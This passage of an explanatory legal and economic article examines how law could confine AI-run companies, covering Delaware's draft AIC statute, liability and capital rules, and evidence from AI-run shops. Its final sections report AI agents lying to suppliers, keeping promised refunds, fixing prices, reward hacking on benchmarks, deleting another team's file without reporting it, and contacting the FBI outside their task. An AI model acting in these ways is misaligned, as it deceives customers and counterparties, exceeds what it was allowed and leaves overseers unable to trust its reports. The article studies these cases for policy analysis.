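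However, several provisions seem to assume that an AI-run company can act outside its purpose. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can dissolve a company for doing so. The member loses its protection from liability if it caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the purpose. This liability rule would matter less if every contract outside the purpose were void, though it would still matter to someone the business had injured. A court could reasonably hold such contracts valid or void, and one more sentence in the bill would settle the question.

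The draft's other limits are clearer. The table sorts the main ones by whether they withhold legal power, impose a duty or attach a condition.

| Limit | Kind | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The company has powers only within its statement of purpose | Withheld power | Unclear for contracts. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask the court to dissolve the company |
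| Only the member can sue in the company's name | Withheld power | A lawsuit that the agent starts by itself should fail |
| The agent must follow the operating agreement and record its actions | Duty | The member can replace the agent |
| The participant may test only with entities | Duty | The Administrator can suspend or revoke participation |
| The member must keep the company adequately capitalised | Duty, and a condition of part of the member's protection | Creditors can enforce the missing contribution, and the court can dissolve the company |
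| The business must stay within the approved application | Condition | The Administrator can suspend or revoke participation and order dissolution |
| The company must have a member | Condition | The company dissolves |

Conditions usually harm anyone with pending business, but the draft reduces that harm. A dissolved company must still pay its debts and can keep trading for a reasonable time while it sells its assets. Customers with cargo at sea would have some protection if whoever winds up the company can run it without the agent.

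### Could it do anything an ordinary company can?

The draft calls an AI-run company an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Its principal author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware, "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company." That is nearly right about the choice of business, since a founder could propose almost anything except a bank. When the reporter asked about a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz replied "fair enough" but doubted that any company would try it. Chapter 81 does not exclude such a plant, but the committee could refuse the application, and Delaware could not waive federal nuclear law.

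Once formed, an AI-run company has powers only for its stated business, whereas an ordinary Delaware corporation can switch from freight to racehorses without changing its powers. The AI-run company can have only one owner, cannot be a member of another AI-run company, and must finish its trial within two years. It can test its innovation only with entities.

Section 81-702 lets only the member decide whether the company sues, so the agent also couldn't use the courts as freely as the draft's supporters suggest. Zeberkiewicz mentioned filing lawsuits as something agents might do, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the company could sue "at the agent's direction". But a freight AI that wanted to drive small hauliers out of business with trivial claims would need its owner to bring them. A court could apply this limit more easily than section 81-204 because the limit doesn't depend on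 anyone's view of what the company's purpose covers.

### Arguments over the Delaware plan

Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that AI agents will trade whether or not the law provides for them, and a ban would push the activity offshore or onto anonymous computer networks. A registered company would give injured people somebody to sue, while the sandbox would tie liability to capital and let officials shut a system down. They add that earlier inventions such as the public benefit corporation were also controversial before they became common.

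Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the plan, said Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms and that no party was clearly accountable when such agents went wrong. That overstates the gap, at least for contracts, because a contract made through an AI today binds the firm that deployed it. Under the draft, the contract would bind a separate company, and the owner would usually not be liable for the debt. The change might help people who could not find out who was behind an agent, but those who already knew could have fewer assets to claim against.

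Another weakness of the offshore argument is that founders may be able to avoid purpose limits without leaving the United States. Nay argued in 2023 that the law of several US states does not clearly prevent an AI from running a company with no human in charge. If he is right, a founder could try an ordinary LLC, and the draft does nothing to close that route. The sandbox therefore has to attract people, mainly by offering owners extra protection. If the company had enough capital when it acted, the owner would not be liable merely because the company was the owner's instrument or agent. The Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker thought this protection too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that other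 legal scholars have asked who would be liable for an agent's bad behaviour.

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to request documents about the plan. He asked about safety assessments and industry's role, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, TechSpot reported. The committee announced an investigation into "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency" in a press release listed by Targeted News Service. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

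The draft's text clearly supports the complaint about transparency. As Quinn points out, it would exempt many records submitted to the regulators from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Other agencies could see them, but the public could not. Confidentiality may be necessary to attract companies with trade secrets, but it would make the purpose limit harder to enforce, because the approved application would be among the confidential records. A supplier could look up the company's stated purpose but not the narrower scope the committee had approved, and so could not recognise or report a breach of that scope.

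The Secretary of State would also hold a great deal of power, chairing the committee, administering the sandbox, setting the minimum capital and appointing two of the voting members. The office has an interest in the form's success. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to that revenue. A regulator who wants the experiment to succeed may be slow to suspend a well-known participant, but the Attorney General can apply to the court independently.

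### Argentina's non-human corporations

Argentina's 2026 bill would create a "non-human corporation". President Javier Milei made the case for AI in a Financial Times article, "Argentina invites AI to free itself". *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists that article among its sources, along with another from the same newspaper, "We must not grant AI agents legal personhood".

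Milei's title suggests more independence than the bill would provide, because a non-human corporation would still need a human promoter and a human representative. A promoter sets up a company, and the job usually ends once the company exists. A representative stays and gives courts and officials a person to contact. Neither role necessarily carries the powers that Delaware's draft gives to the member, who can replace the agent or close the company. The Argentine representative's ability to restrain an AI would depend on having those powers and having something to lose by not using them.

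### Holding companies and series companies

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), independent researcher Karsten Brensing proposes a structure of two companies based on existing European law. He thinks no new type of company is necessary. An operating company makes contracts and owns assets, and an AI runs it from day to day. A holding company, controlled by a human, owns the operating company and serves as its director. The holding company can veto the AI's decisions or shut it down. Brensing suggests Cyprus or Malta because both allow one company to be a director of another, and he is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

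The purpose clauses in the operating company's articles would forbid weapons work and human rights violations, and would require quarterly public reports and an annual outside audit. Half of the net profit would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. The company would keep the other half to expand its capabilities and remain stable. Changing the clauses would require a public justification, a consultation and an external review, whereas Delaware lets the owner amend the purpose at any time.

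These clauses forbid some activities and fix what happens to the profits, but they do not confine the AI to one line of business. A company that arranged freight could switch to trading currencies without breaching them. An operator could add a narrow business purpose, but a contract outside that purpose might still be valid, as it would be in the UK.

Brensing relies more on "exit triggers". A serious security breach or a systematic departure from the purpose would suspend the AI's autonomy immediately, and the holding company would take direct control. Persistent losses or several well-founded complaints would lead to a review. If the company had to close, it would publish its reasons and distribute its remaining assets according to its purpose. The word "systematic" is open to dispute, since an AI might complete one very large deal outside its purpose before anyone could call its behaviour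 systematic.

Critics might object that the two companies only shift responsibility between them, leaving the humans behind the holding company as well protected as before. Brensing answers that the operating company gives victims a clear party to sue first, and that courts can hold a company's owners liable when it has been used to evade legal obligations. He also describes the holding company as bearing ultimate liability. But a holding company is usually a limited company too, so it can pay only what it owns, and courts hold owners liable only in fairly exceptional cases.

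Brensing wants cooperation between humans and AI to replace human dominance, and he counts "arbitrary shutdown" among the human abuses that the structure should discourage. A holding company that stopped its AI without explanation would suffer reputational damage and perhaps legal trouble. This risk might protect an AI with morally important interests, if any such AI exists. But it would also make a nervous director hesitate when the evidence of a breach was incomplete, as it usually would be when stopping the AI would do the most good.

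A 2025 proposal by Okuno and Okuno, as Brensing summarises it, would instead use a series LLC, a single company divided into compartments, called series, that can each hold their own assets and bear their own debts. The master company would administer the AI model, and each use of the model would have its own series and operating agreement. If one series arranged freight and another ran a warehouse, a creditor of the freight series would normally have no claim on the warehouse.

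Dividing a company into series fits a narrow grant of rights well, because a regulator could close one series and leave the others trading. But although each series has its own assets and debts, the same model may make the decisions in all of them. For example, a warehouse series could fill its cold stores just before a fish-trading series bought the catch that local fishermen could no longer store. Each series would have kept to its own purpose, so a regulator who examined them one at a time could miss the scheme. Somebody would have to review all the series together.

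### Where human control could become nominal

Each of these designs depends on a human with authority over the AI. Ownership could be a strong form of control because an owner can replace the agent without first proving a breach in court. It is much less useful if the owner does not know what the agent is doing or is happy to keep the profits. Delaware's draft addresses this by making the member liable for business outside the company's purpose that the member should have known about, so deliberately avoiding the records would be no protection. Still, an agent that signs thousands of contracts a week would produce more records than any human could read, and a court might find that a reasonable owner would have missed the relevant one.

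*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the Northwestern University Law Review, proposes allowing AI managers only in private, noncorporate firms. Another legal person, such as a company, can already manage these firms, so there may be several companies between a firm and any human manager.

The draft forbids one AI-run company from being the member of another. But an ordinary Delaware LLC, as a noncorporate firm, could be the member, and the draft does not forbid an AI-run company from owning that LLC. The committee could refuse such an arrangement if it noticed, but a simple ban on indirect ownership would be safer.

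The draft does require a human contact. The member must name a person, the "member representative", to the company's registered agent, which receives legal documents on the company's behalf. The representative can act for the member and must accept the authority of Delaware's courts. But the draft sets no minimum knowledge or experience for the job, and no limit on how many companies one person can represent. It also lets an agent sign official filings for the member, and doesn't require that agent to be human. A member could perhaps authorise the AI to file changes to the statement of purpose that is supposed to restrain it.

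*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a corporation for AI agents in which anyone holding a secret digital "owner key" can legally act for the company. In its example, an AI with the master key starts seventeen copies of itself and gives each a token with limited authority. One copy can inspect network settings but not change them, and another can approve purchases of up to $100. Unlike a purpose clause, the tokens let a system that checks them block a $200 purchase before it happens. But in the example the AI with the master key sets these limits for its copies and has no comparable limits itself. If the human owner had not kept a copy of that key, the owner could not act for the company.

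## Who is bound and who pays when an AI exceeds its purpose

When nothing blocks an unwanted purchase, courts have to decide afterwards whether it binds the company and who bears the loss. A hypothetical case helps answer both questions.

An AI-run company's purpose, under its founding certificate, is to resell spare parts for commercial refrigerators. The company has one human owner and $1 million in assets. Its agent buys electricity for the warehouse, notices that the price varies a lot from week to week, and starts to speculate by contracting for next month's power, hoping to sell it for more. Later it buys a large battery, which it charges when power is cheap and discharges when power is expensive. No one instructed the agent to do any of this, and the only rule against it is the purpose clause in the certificate.

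### Whether the electricity contracts bind

The company must honour an electricity contract if it had the legal power to make one and its agent had actual or apparent authority to act for it. An ordinary company in the UK or Delaware would have that power, because statutes protect outsiders from limits on a company's purpose. Delaware's AI-company draft does not settle whether an AI company would have it too.

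Actual authority is the authority the company has given its agent, expressly or by implication. The parts agent has implied authority to buy electricity for the warehouse, since a warehouse needs lighting, but not to bet on next month's price. Apparent authority arises when the company's own words or conduct lead an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent has authority. The agent's own assurance does not count. If the owner signed the form that opened the trading account, the power seller could rely on that. If the agent opened the account by itself, the seller would need something else, such as a run of earlier trades that the company had paid for without complaint. The seller's risk is therefore greatest on the first trade and falls as the company pays for more of them.

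The owner can also ratify a contract, which means approving it afterwards. Knowingly keeping the profit usually counts as approval. If the owner keeps the profit from a contract in January and then tries to disown a losing one in February, the January profit gives the seller good evidence that the AI had apparent authority in February.

A seller who cannot bind a company because the person claiming to act for it lacked authority can normally recover the loss from that person. An AI agent is only property, so, as *Operational Agency* (2026) points out, it incurs no direct liability, and the seller cannot recover from it.

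All this assumes that an AI can be a legal agent, as it would be under Delaware's draft. Elsewhere the law mostly treats software as a tool. Chesterman points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, upholds deals made by electronic agents without treating the machines as persons. He compares an algorithm's error to a slip of the pen, which binds the author. That approach is harder on the parts company than agency law, because the company cannot argue that a tool exceeded its authority.

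*How to Count AIs* proposes the same result, since an A-corp could not argue that a subordinate AI had acted ultra vires (beyond its authority). The company would bear the loss if it handed out credentials carelessly, and investigators could trace each trade back through the chain of tokens to the master key. The owner could have stopped the first electricity trade by limiting the agent's token to parts suppliers. But the agent also needs to pay the warehouse's electricity bill, and a token that lets it spend $5,000 a month on electricity could be used for speculative trades as well as the bill.

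### Who owns the battery and the profits

Whatever the agent validly buys belongs to the company. The owner owns the company but not the battery, and the AI owns nothing. Buying the battery for the wrong purpose does not undo the sale. If a contract fails for lack of authority, each side generally returns what it received, and the company pays a reasonable price for any power it has already used.

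The company's existing creditors are the most likely to feel cheated. Suppose a repair shop has paid $40,000 in advance for compressors. It accepted the fairly small risk that a parts dealer might fail, and had no reason to think about electricity prices. If the agent's bets lose most of the company's assets, the shop must share what remains with the power sellers, who may come first if they took collateral. Protecting the power sellers' contracts therefore shifts part of the loss to other outsiders who were just as innocent.

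The agent's bets may also be good for the company but bad overall. Suppose a trade has an even chance of making $3 million or losing $4 million, for an average loss of $500,000. The company can lose only the $1 million it has, so on average it gains $1 million and its creditors lose $1.5 million. An agent that aims to increase the company's expected profit would take the bet.

### Who compensates the neighbours

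One summer the battery catches fire and destroys the workshops next door, causing $10 million of damage. The neighbours never made a contract with the company, so their claim does not depend on the agent's authority to trade. If the law makes the company liable for the fire, the company cannot defend itself by arguing that its purpose covers spare parts and not batteries. An employer can sometimes avoid paying for harm caused by an employee acting outside the job, but *How to Count AIs* would deny an A-corp that defence too.

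The company has only $1 million, so the neighbours are still owed $9 million. Limited liability normally protects the owner's other property. Courts make exceptions when an owner has given the company too little capital, mixed its money with personal funds or used it for fraud, and owners are always liable for their own wrongdoing. The neighbours might argue that the owner was careless to let the agent spend money without a cap. *Operational Agency* describes a "doctrinally conservative path" in which evidence about how an AI operates substitutes for evidence of human fault. For example, if the agent had started doing other business during testing, deploying it without a cap would look careless.

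The neighbours could also sue the developer of the AI model, but that would be hard, at least in the United States. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that an influential 1998 restatement of the law moved design defects from strict liability, where fault is irrelevant, to a comparison of risks and benefits that is closer to negligence. The developer would argue that customers pay for the model's ability to spot profitable trades, and that the owner chose what to connect the model to. Unless the neighbours have their own insurance, they may bear most of the loss.

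### Who could be prosecuted

Exceeding a purpose clause is not in itself a crime, but some ways of making money from electricity are. *How to Count AIs* cites work by David Byrd in which AI agents trained to trade stocks developed pump-and-dump strategies without being asked to. These strategies push up a share's price before selling it. Suppose the parts agent spreads a false report of a power station failure just before it sells electricity.

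The company is the obvious defendant. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for its employees' acts. But fraud requires a guilty state of mind, which prosecutors normally find in an employee, and here no human knew about the report. The presumption of intent in Delaware's draft might supply the required state of mind if a criminal court accepted it. The owner would be guilty if they had ordered the report or knowingly helped with it, and perhaps if they had deliberately avoided learning the facts, but not merely for owning the company.

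Chesterman notes that a few writers have proposed trying robots as criminals and punishing them by reprogramming or destroying them. The owner of a faulty machine might reprogram or destroy it without a trial.

### The judgment-proof problem

The fire was also preventable. Suppose the battery had a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and a fire suppression system costing $50,000 a year would have removed the risk. The expected loss was $100,000 a year, so the system was worth buying. But the company could lose only its $1 million, so its own expected loss was $10,000 a year, a fifth of what the system cost.

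Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment cannot take what a defendant does not have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the simplest case: someone with $30,000 treats an accident costing $100,000 exactly like one costing $30,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the injurer's costs as

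x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, y is the injurer's assets and h is the harm. Society's costs are x + p(x) × h. The two match only when y is at least as large as h. When it is smaller, the injurer spends too little on care. The parts company would start to find the $50,000 system worthwhile only if it had more than $5 million to lose.

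The injurer may also take up an activity that nobody should. If the battery earned $40,000 a year before accident losses, the company would expect to keep $30,000, but society would be $60,000 a year worse off once the neighbours' losses are counted. Society would still lose $10,000 a year with the fire system, so the best outcome would be to have no battery.

A negligence rule helps with cheap precautions. If the company pays for every fire regardless of fault, a $6,000 alarm that halves the risk saves it only $5,000 a year, so it will not buy one. If the company pays only when it has been careless, and a court would count the alarm as sufficient care, buying the alarm removes all $10,000 of expected liability. Shavell showed that negligence therefore produces proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. A negligence rule still would not have led this company to buy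 the $50,000 system.

Power sellers can protect themselves by demanding collateral or a higher price. The neighbours cannot, because they never chose to deal with the company.

### Splitting one business into many companies

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that owners of AI-run businesses could get round a requirement that the company hold more capital unusually easily. In an economic model summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and examines when the people involved would still take efficient care. Because an AI entity costs almost nothing to create, an owner can divide a business among many entities with little capital each. Zucca finds that even entities of a few units each preserve most of the liability shield.

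The parts company can illustrate the result, though the numbers are not Zucca's. Suppose its owner has $1 million to invest in total and ten battery sites, each with a 1% risk of a $10 million fire. If the fires are independent, the owner's expected yearly loss is A × (1 − (1 − p)^k), where A is the total capital, p is the risk at each site and k is the number of sites in each company.

| Sites in each company | Number of companies | Capital in each | Owner's expected yearly loss |
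|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $1 million | about $95,600 |
| 2 | 5 | $200,000 | $19,900 |
| 1 | 10 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The expected harm to the neighbours is $1 million a year in every row. Splitting the business into pairs of sites already removes almost four-fifths of the owner's expected loss.

Owners were dividing businesses into separate companies to limit their liability long before AI. In Walkovszky v Carlton (1966), a New York taxi owner had ten companies with two cabs each, and each cab carried only the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that an injured pedestrian could not reach the owner's personal assets merely because the owner had divided the fleet this way.

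*How to Count AIs* expects less splitting into separate companies, because each new company must be registered and funded, and having many of them would get in the way of running the business. It says this is why AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This is a fair point about human administration, but an AI could handle much of the extra paperwork. The fixed cost of each registration would matter more, and a legislature could raise it, though someone with ten sites might still find ten fees worth paying.

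### One defect in every company

Zucca's second result concerns AI-run companies with different owners that use the same model. Imagine 1,000 parts companies, each with one battery and a 1% yearly risk of fire. If the fires are independent, about ten happen each year. An insurer can charge each company $100,000, collect $100 million and usually pay out about that much. Suppose instead that the risk comes from a flaw in a shared model, which makes every agent overcharge its battery in the same rare weather. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year all 1,000 batteries burn and cause $10 billion of damage. The average yearly damage is the same, but the insurer has only $100 million in premiums to pay with.

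No parts company can repair the model, so the developer's incentive matters most. Zucca finds that under current liability rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm the model's defects cause. He compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who hold the senior claims but cannot price the risk.

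Regulators often make such a lender keep at least 5% of the risk to give it a reason to lend carefully. Zucca concludes that a model developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, it would have to bear the full harm. He adds that the 5% rule serves a different purpose, so the comparison shows only how far existing practice is from what AI would need.

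In the invented case, the 1,000 companies could pay $1 billion between them, leaving $9 billion unpaid. Spread over a century, the unpaid loss is $90 million a year. If repairing the model cost $20 million a year, a developer that bore nearly all of that loss would make the repair, but one that bore 5% would not, because it would expect to save only $4.5 million a year.

Zucca's third result is about how regulators set capital. Insurance rules commonly require enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible years, or all but the worst one in 200. If the shared flaw had a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster each year, the disaster would fall entirely within the 0.5% of years that the rule leaves out. A developer that cut the chance to 0.1% would not be allowed to hold less capital.

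He therefore proposes that courts add together the liability of all entities under common control, which would put the owner of ten battery sites back in the top row of the table. Developers would be liable for harm from defects in their models and would hold capital to pay for it. Regulators would judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

It is hard to say what counts as a "defect" under these proposals. Overcharging a battery clearly does. It is much less clear that buying a battery does, when the owner told the AI to make money and only the purpose clause hinted that its business was refrigerator parts. Such a rule could make a developer pay for some breaches of purpose, but the developer would dispute many of them. Few developers could pay $10 billion, either. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes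 holding AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage, partly to encourage them to monitor one another.

### The Roman peculium

Roman law faced a similar problem with enslaved people who ran businesses. A slave could own nothing, but a master could set aside a fund, the peculium, which the slave managed and traded with but the master still owned. If the slave failed to pay a debt, the creditor could sue the master, but normally only for up to the value of the fund and any benefit the master had received from the deal. Chesterman notes that Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have drawn on the peculium as a model for AI.

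The cap did not apply if the master had authorised the particular deal, or had appointed the slave to manage a business and the deal fell within that appointment. The master then owed the whole amount. Under this rule, the parts company's owner would be fully liable for unpaid bearings and compressors, but the power sellers could collect only from the fund. A modern company caps the owner's liability for both kinds of debt. The Roman rule gave outsiders a good reason to check what the manager had been appointed to do, while deals outside that job still had some value.

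When a slave injured someone or damaged property, the master could either pay compensation or hand over the slave. The same rule would give less protection to people harmed by an AI. Handing over a slave cost the master a great deal, whereas an owner who hands over one copy of an AI model can start another.

The peculium also gave slaves a personal reason to trade carefully, because they could sometimes use it to buy their freedom. A fund restrains an AI in this way only if losing the money would frustrate one of its goals.

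### Remedies that act on humans

Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see what the company does. An insurer that covered the full $10 million would charge $100,000 a year without the fire system and almost nothing with it, so the company would buy the system. If the insurer could not tell whether the company had the system, it would charge the same either way, and a fully insured company would have no reason to install one. Shavell observed that insurers can check safety equipment more easily than they can check how well a firm trains its staff. An AI's tendencies are more like staff training, because an insurer could read the agent's logs and still not know what the agent would do in a new market.

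An AI-run company could also lose its insurance cover by acting outside its purpose, which is when its neighbours need that cover most. A parts dealer's policy, for example, would probably exclude large batteries. Many countries address a similar problem in motor insurance by requiring the insurer to pay the victim first and then letting it recover the money from the driver. A legislature could copy that rule for AI-run companies, though those that keep to their purpose would pay higher premiums.

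A minimum capital requirement does not weaken care as insurance can, but it can exclude too many businesses. A $10 million minimum would give the parts company the right incentives, but it would also shut out every dealer that could afford the $100,000 of expected harm but not the full $10 million. Shavell found that the best minimum is lower than the possible harm for this reason. Delaware's draft leaves the figure to an official, who would presumably base it on the risks of selling refrigerator parts. The agent could also lose the capital on electricity before the battery caught fire.

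*How to Count AIs* favours limited liability for owners as a starting point, on the grounds that punishing a human who could not practicably have prevented the harm deters nobody. Liability would not make such an owner more careful, but it could still affect whether they use the agent at all. An owner who had to pay for all the harm it caused might decide that an agent with an open-ended budget was not worth having, even if they had no way to supervise each trade. The paper does leave room for unlimited liability if experience shows a need for it. Baeyaert, in *Beyond Personhood*, would grant AI only limited recognition in fields such as financial services and keep humans ultimately accountable.

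Fines have the same cap as compensation. A $5 million fine cannot take more than $1 million from the parts company, and once the company is insolvent, the fine may leave less money for the neighbours. Prison can deter an owner who has no assets left to lose, but only from conduct that is a crime. In this case, a fire code requiring the suppression system would have been simpler than any of these remedies, although an inspector would first have had to know that the parts dealer had a battery.

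### Whether a sanction could deter the AI itself

*How to Count AIs* argues that the law should also act on AI agents directly. If a Wal-Mart employee plans a murder, making only Wal-Mart pay would be absurd, because the employee knows about the plan and can most easily stop it. An AI likewise may be the only party that knows what it is about to do. Losing a company's money and computing power would make almost any goal harder to reach, so a system that pursues a goal should avoid acts that lead to that loss, whether or not it is conscious or afraid.

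This is plausible, but the judgment-proof problem then applies to the AI too. If the parts agent's goal is the company's profit, it faces the same $10,000 expected loss as the company and has the same reason to skip the $50,000 fire system. A more capable agent would make this calculation more reliably.

Dissolution could deter an agent more, because it also stops the agent from continuing to operate. If continuing were worth $4 million to the agent's goal, on top of the $1 million in assets, the fire system would just break even. An agent instructed to maximise this quarter's profit would lose much less from dissolution.

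The sanction must also reach the right system. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. The A-corp is meant to solve this by tying the agent's goals to one company's property, so that an AI that loses the company also loses its means of acting. But the owner of the parts company could register a new one the next day and put the same model in charge of it. If the model's goal is only to carry out whatever task it currently has, it loses nothing by the change.

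## How far AI agents keep to the tasks they are given

If a sanction can miss the agent that acted, a purpose limit depends more on whether the agent keeps to its task without the threat of a sanction. A few companies have put AI agents in charge of small businesses, and researchers have studied many more in simulations. The agents running real businesses mostly lost money and let people talk them into bad deals. More capable agents have done better in simulations, but some lied or fixed prices to do so.

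### Agents in charge of real shops

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and had to avoid bankruptcy. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, are rather like a purpose clause. Claudius was to make a profit by stocking a vending machine with popular products from wholesalers, and was not to order far more than the machine could hold. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message customers on the office chat system.

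Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius, an AI agent selling things to an office, lost money, claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees goad it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It kept to its task of selling throughout, and the employees took advantage of it within that task.

Andon Labs also worked on a vending machine that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated into giving away its whole stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts. Company law protects outsiders from limits they could not be expected to know about, but in this case the company was the one that needed protection. A court could reasonably find that someone who talked an agent into an absurd deal was not acting in good faith.

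According to The Decoder, newer models, better software and more bureaucracy made the office shop profitable in a second phase, but the agent still made legal errors and people could still manipulate it. When an employee suggested a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, the agent responded favorably until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered a security guard job at less than California's minimum wage. The agent apparently did not identify anything illegal in what it was proposing.

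Andon Labs gave its next agent, Luna, much more authority. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that Luna runs. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna handles hiring, pricing, stock and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent acts as chief executive in Andon Labs' shops and cafés, with other agents under it for jobs such as purchasing and logistics.

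Luna's early mistakes were the kind a new manager might make. It muddled the staff schedule and, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), bought too many candles. In August it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026). An agent that can forget its own staff policy could also forget a purpose clause, so someone would have to make sure it was given the clause for every decision.

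The shop's record is little evidence of whether Luna would respect a narrow purpose, because Luna was never given one. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes Andon Labs as saying it handed over the space for Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it". Luna's instructions allowed almost any lawful way of making money.

The public may also be misled about who is responsible. Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as "Owner", but Andon Labs signed the lease, and Luna can't legally own anything. A supplier who believed the website might seek payment from Luna.

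The businesses have not done well. By September 2026 Andon Market was losing money, although Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* found that its staff were content. Mona, an AI agent that runs a café in Stockholm, makes fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in. An agent this weak at business is unlikely to corner a market in cold storage. But its failures may be better evidence of how well it runs a shop than of how well it follows rules, and a more capable shopkeeper would have more opportunities to break them.

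### Better business and worse conduct in a simulation

Andon Labs also tests agents on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. In the original version, which Backlund and Petersson described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices over several simulated months. The score is the agent's net worth at the end.

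Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best early model, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. But every model had runs that failed, often after the agent misunderstood when a delivery would arrive. In one run, Claude wrongly concluded that the business had closed, noticed that it was still being charged a daily fee, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. Contacting the FBI was well outside its job of selling snacks, but it did so because it believed the business had closed.

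A second version lasts a simulated year. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished it with an average of about $8,000. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance, and it followed them literally. It promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing machines, it arranged with its rivals to fix prices.

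Price-fixing would be a crime in a real market, but all of these acts served the agent's assigned purpose, so a clause confining the company to vending machines would not have stopped any of them. The instructions were partly to blame, because "whatever it takes" invites this behaviour. Andon Labs also suspected that the model knew it was in a simulation, where no real customer was waiting for a refund. The agent might treat real people better, but a regulator would be unwise to assume so.

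### How often agents cheat

Researchers call this sort of behaviour reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The security company Gray Swan launched the broadest recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which each agent cheated.

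| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists what counted as cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

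These figures measure cheating on set tasks, and no scenario tested whether an agent would stay within a company's legal purpose. An agent that never tampers with a score might still buy a battery for a company that sells refrigerator parts because it thinks the purchase is a good idea. The rates also don't predict how often agents would cheat in real businesses, since ordinary work usually offers fewer chances to cheat than a test built to detect it.

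Even so, the worst model in the tracker cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so the choice of model could matter more than the wording of the purpose clause. Delaware's draft sets no maximum rate of cheating. Even an agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, independently, would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 4.1% per task, the chance would be about 98.5%.

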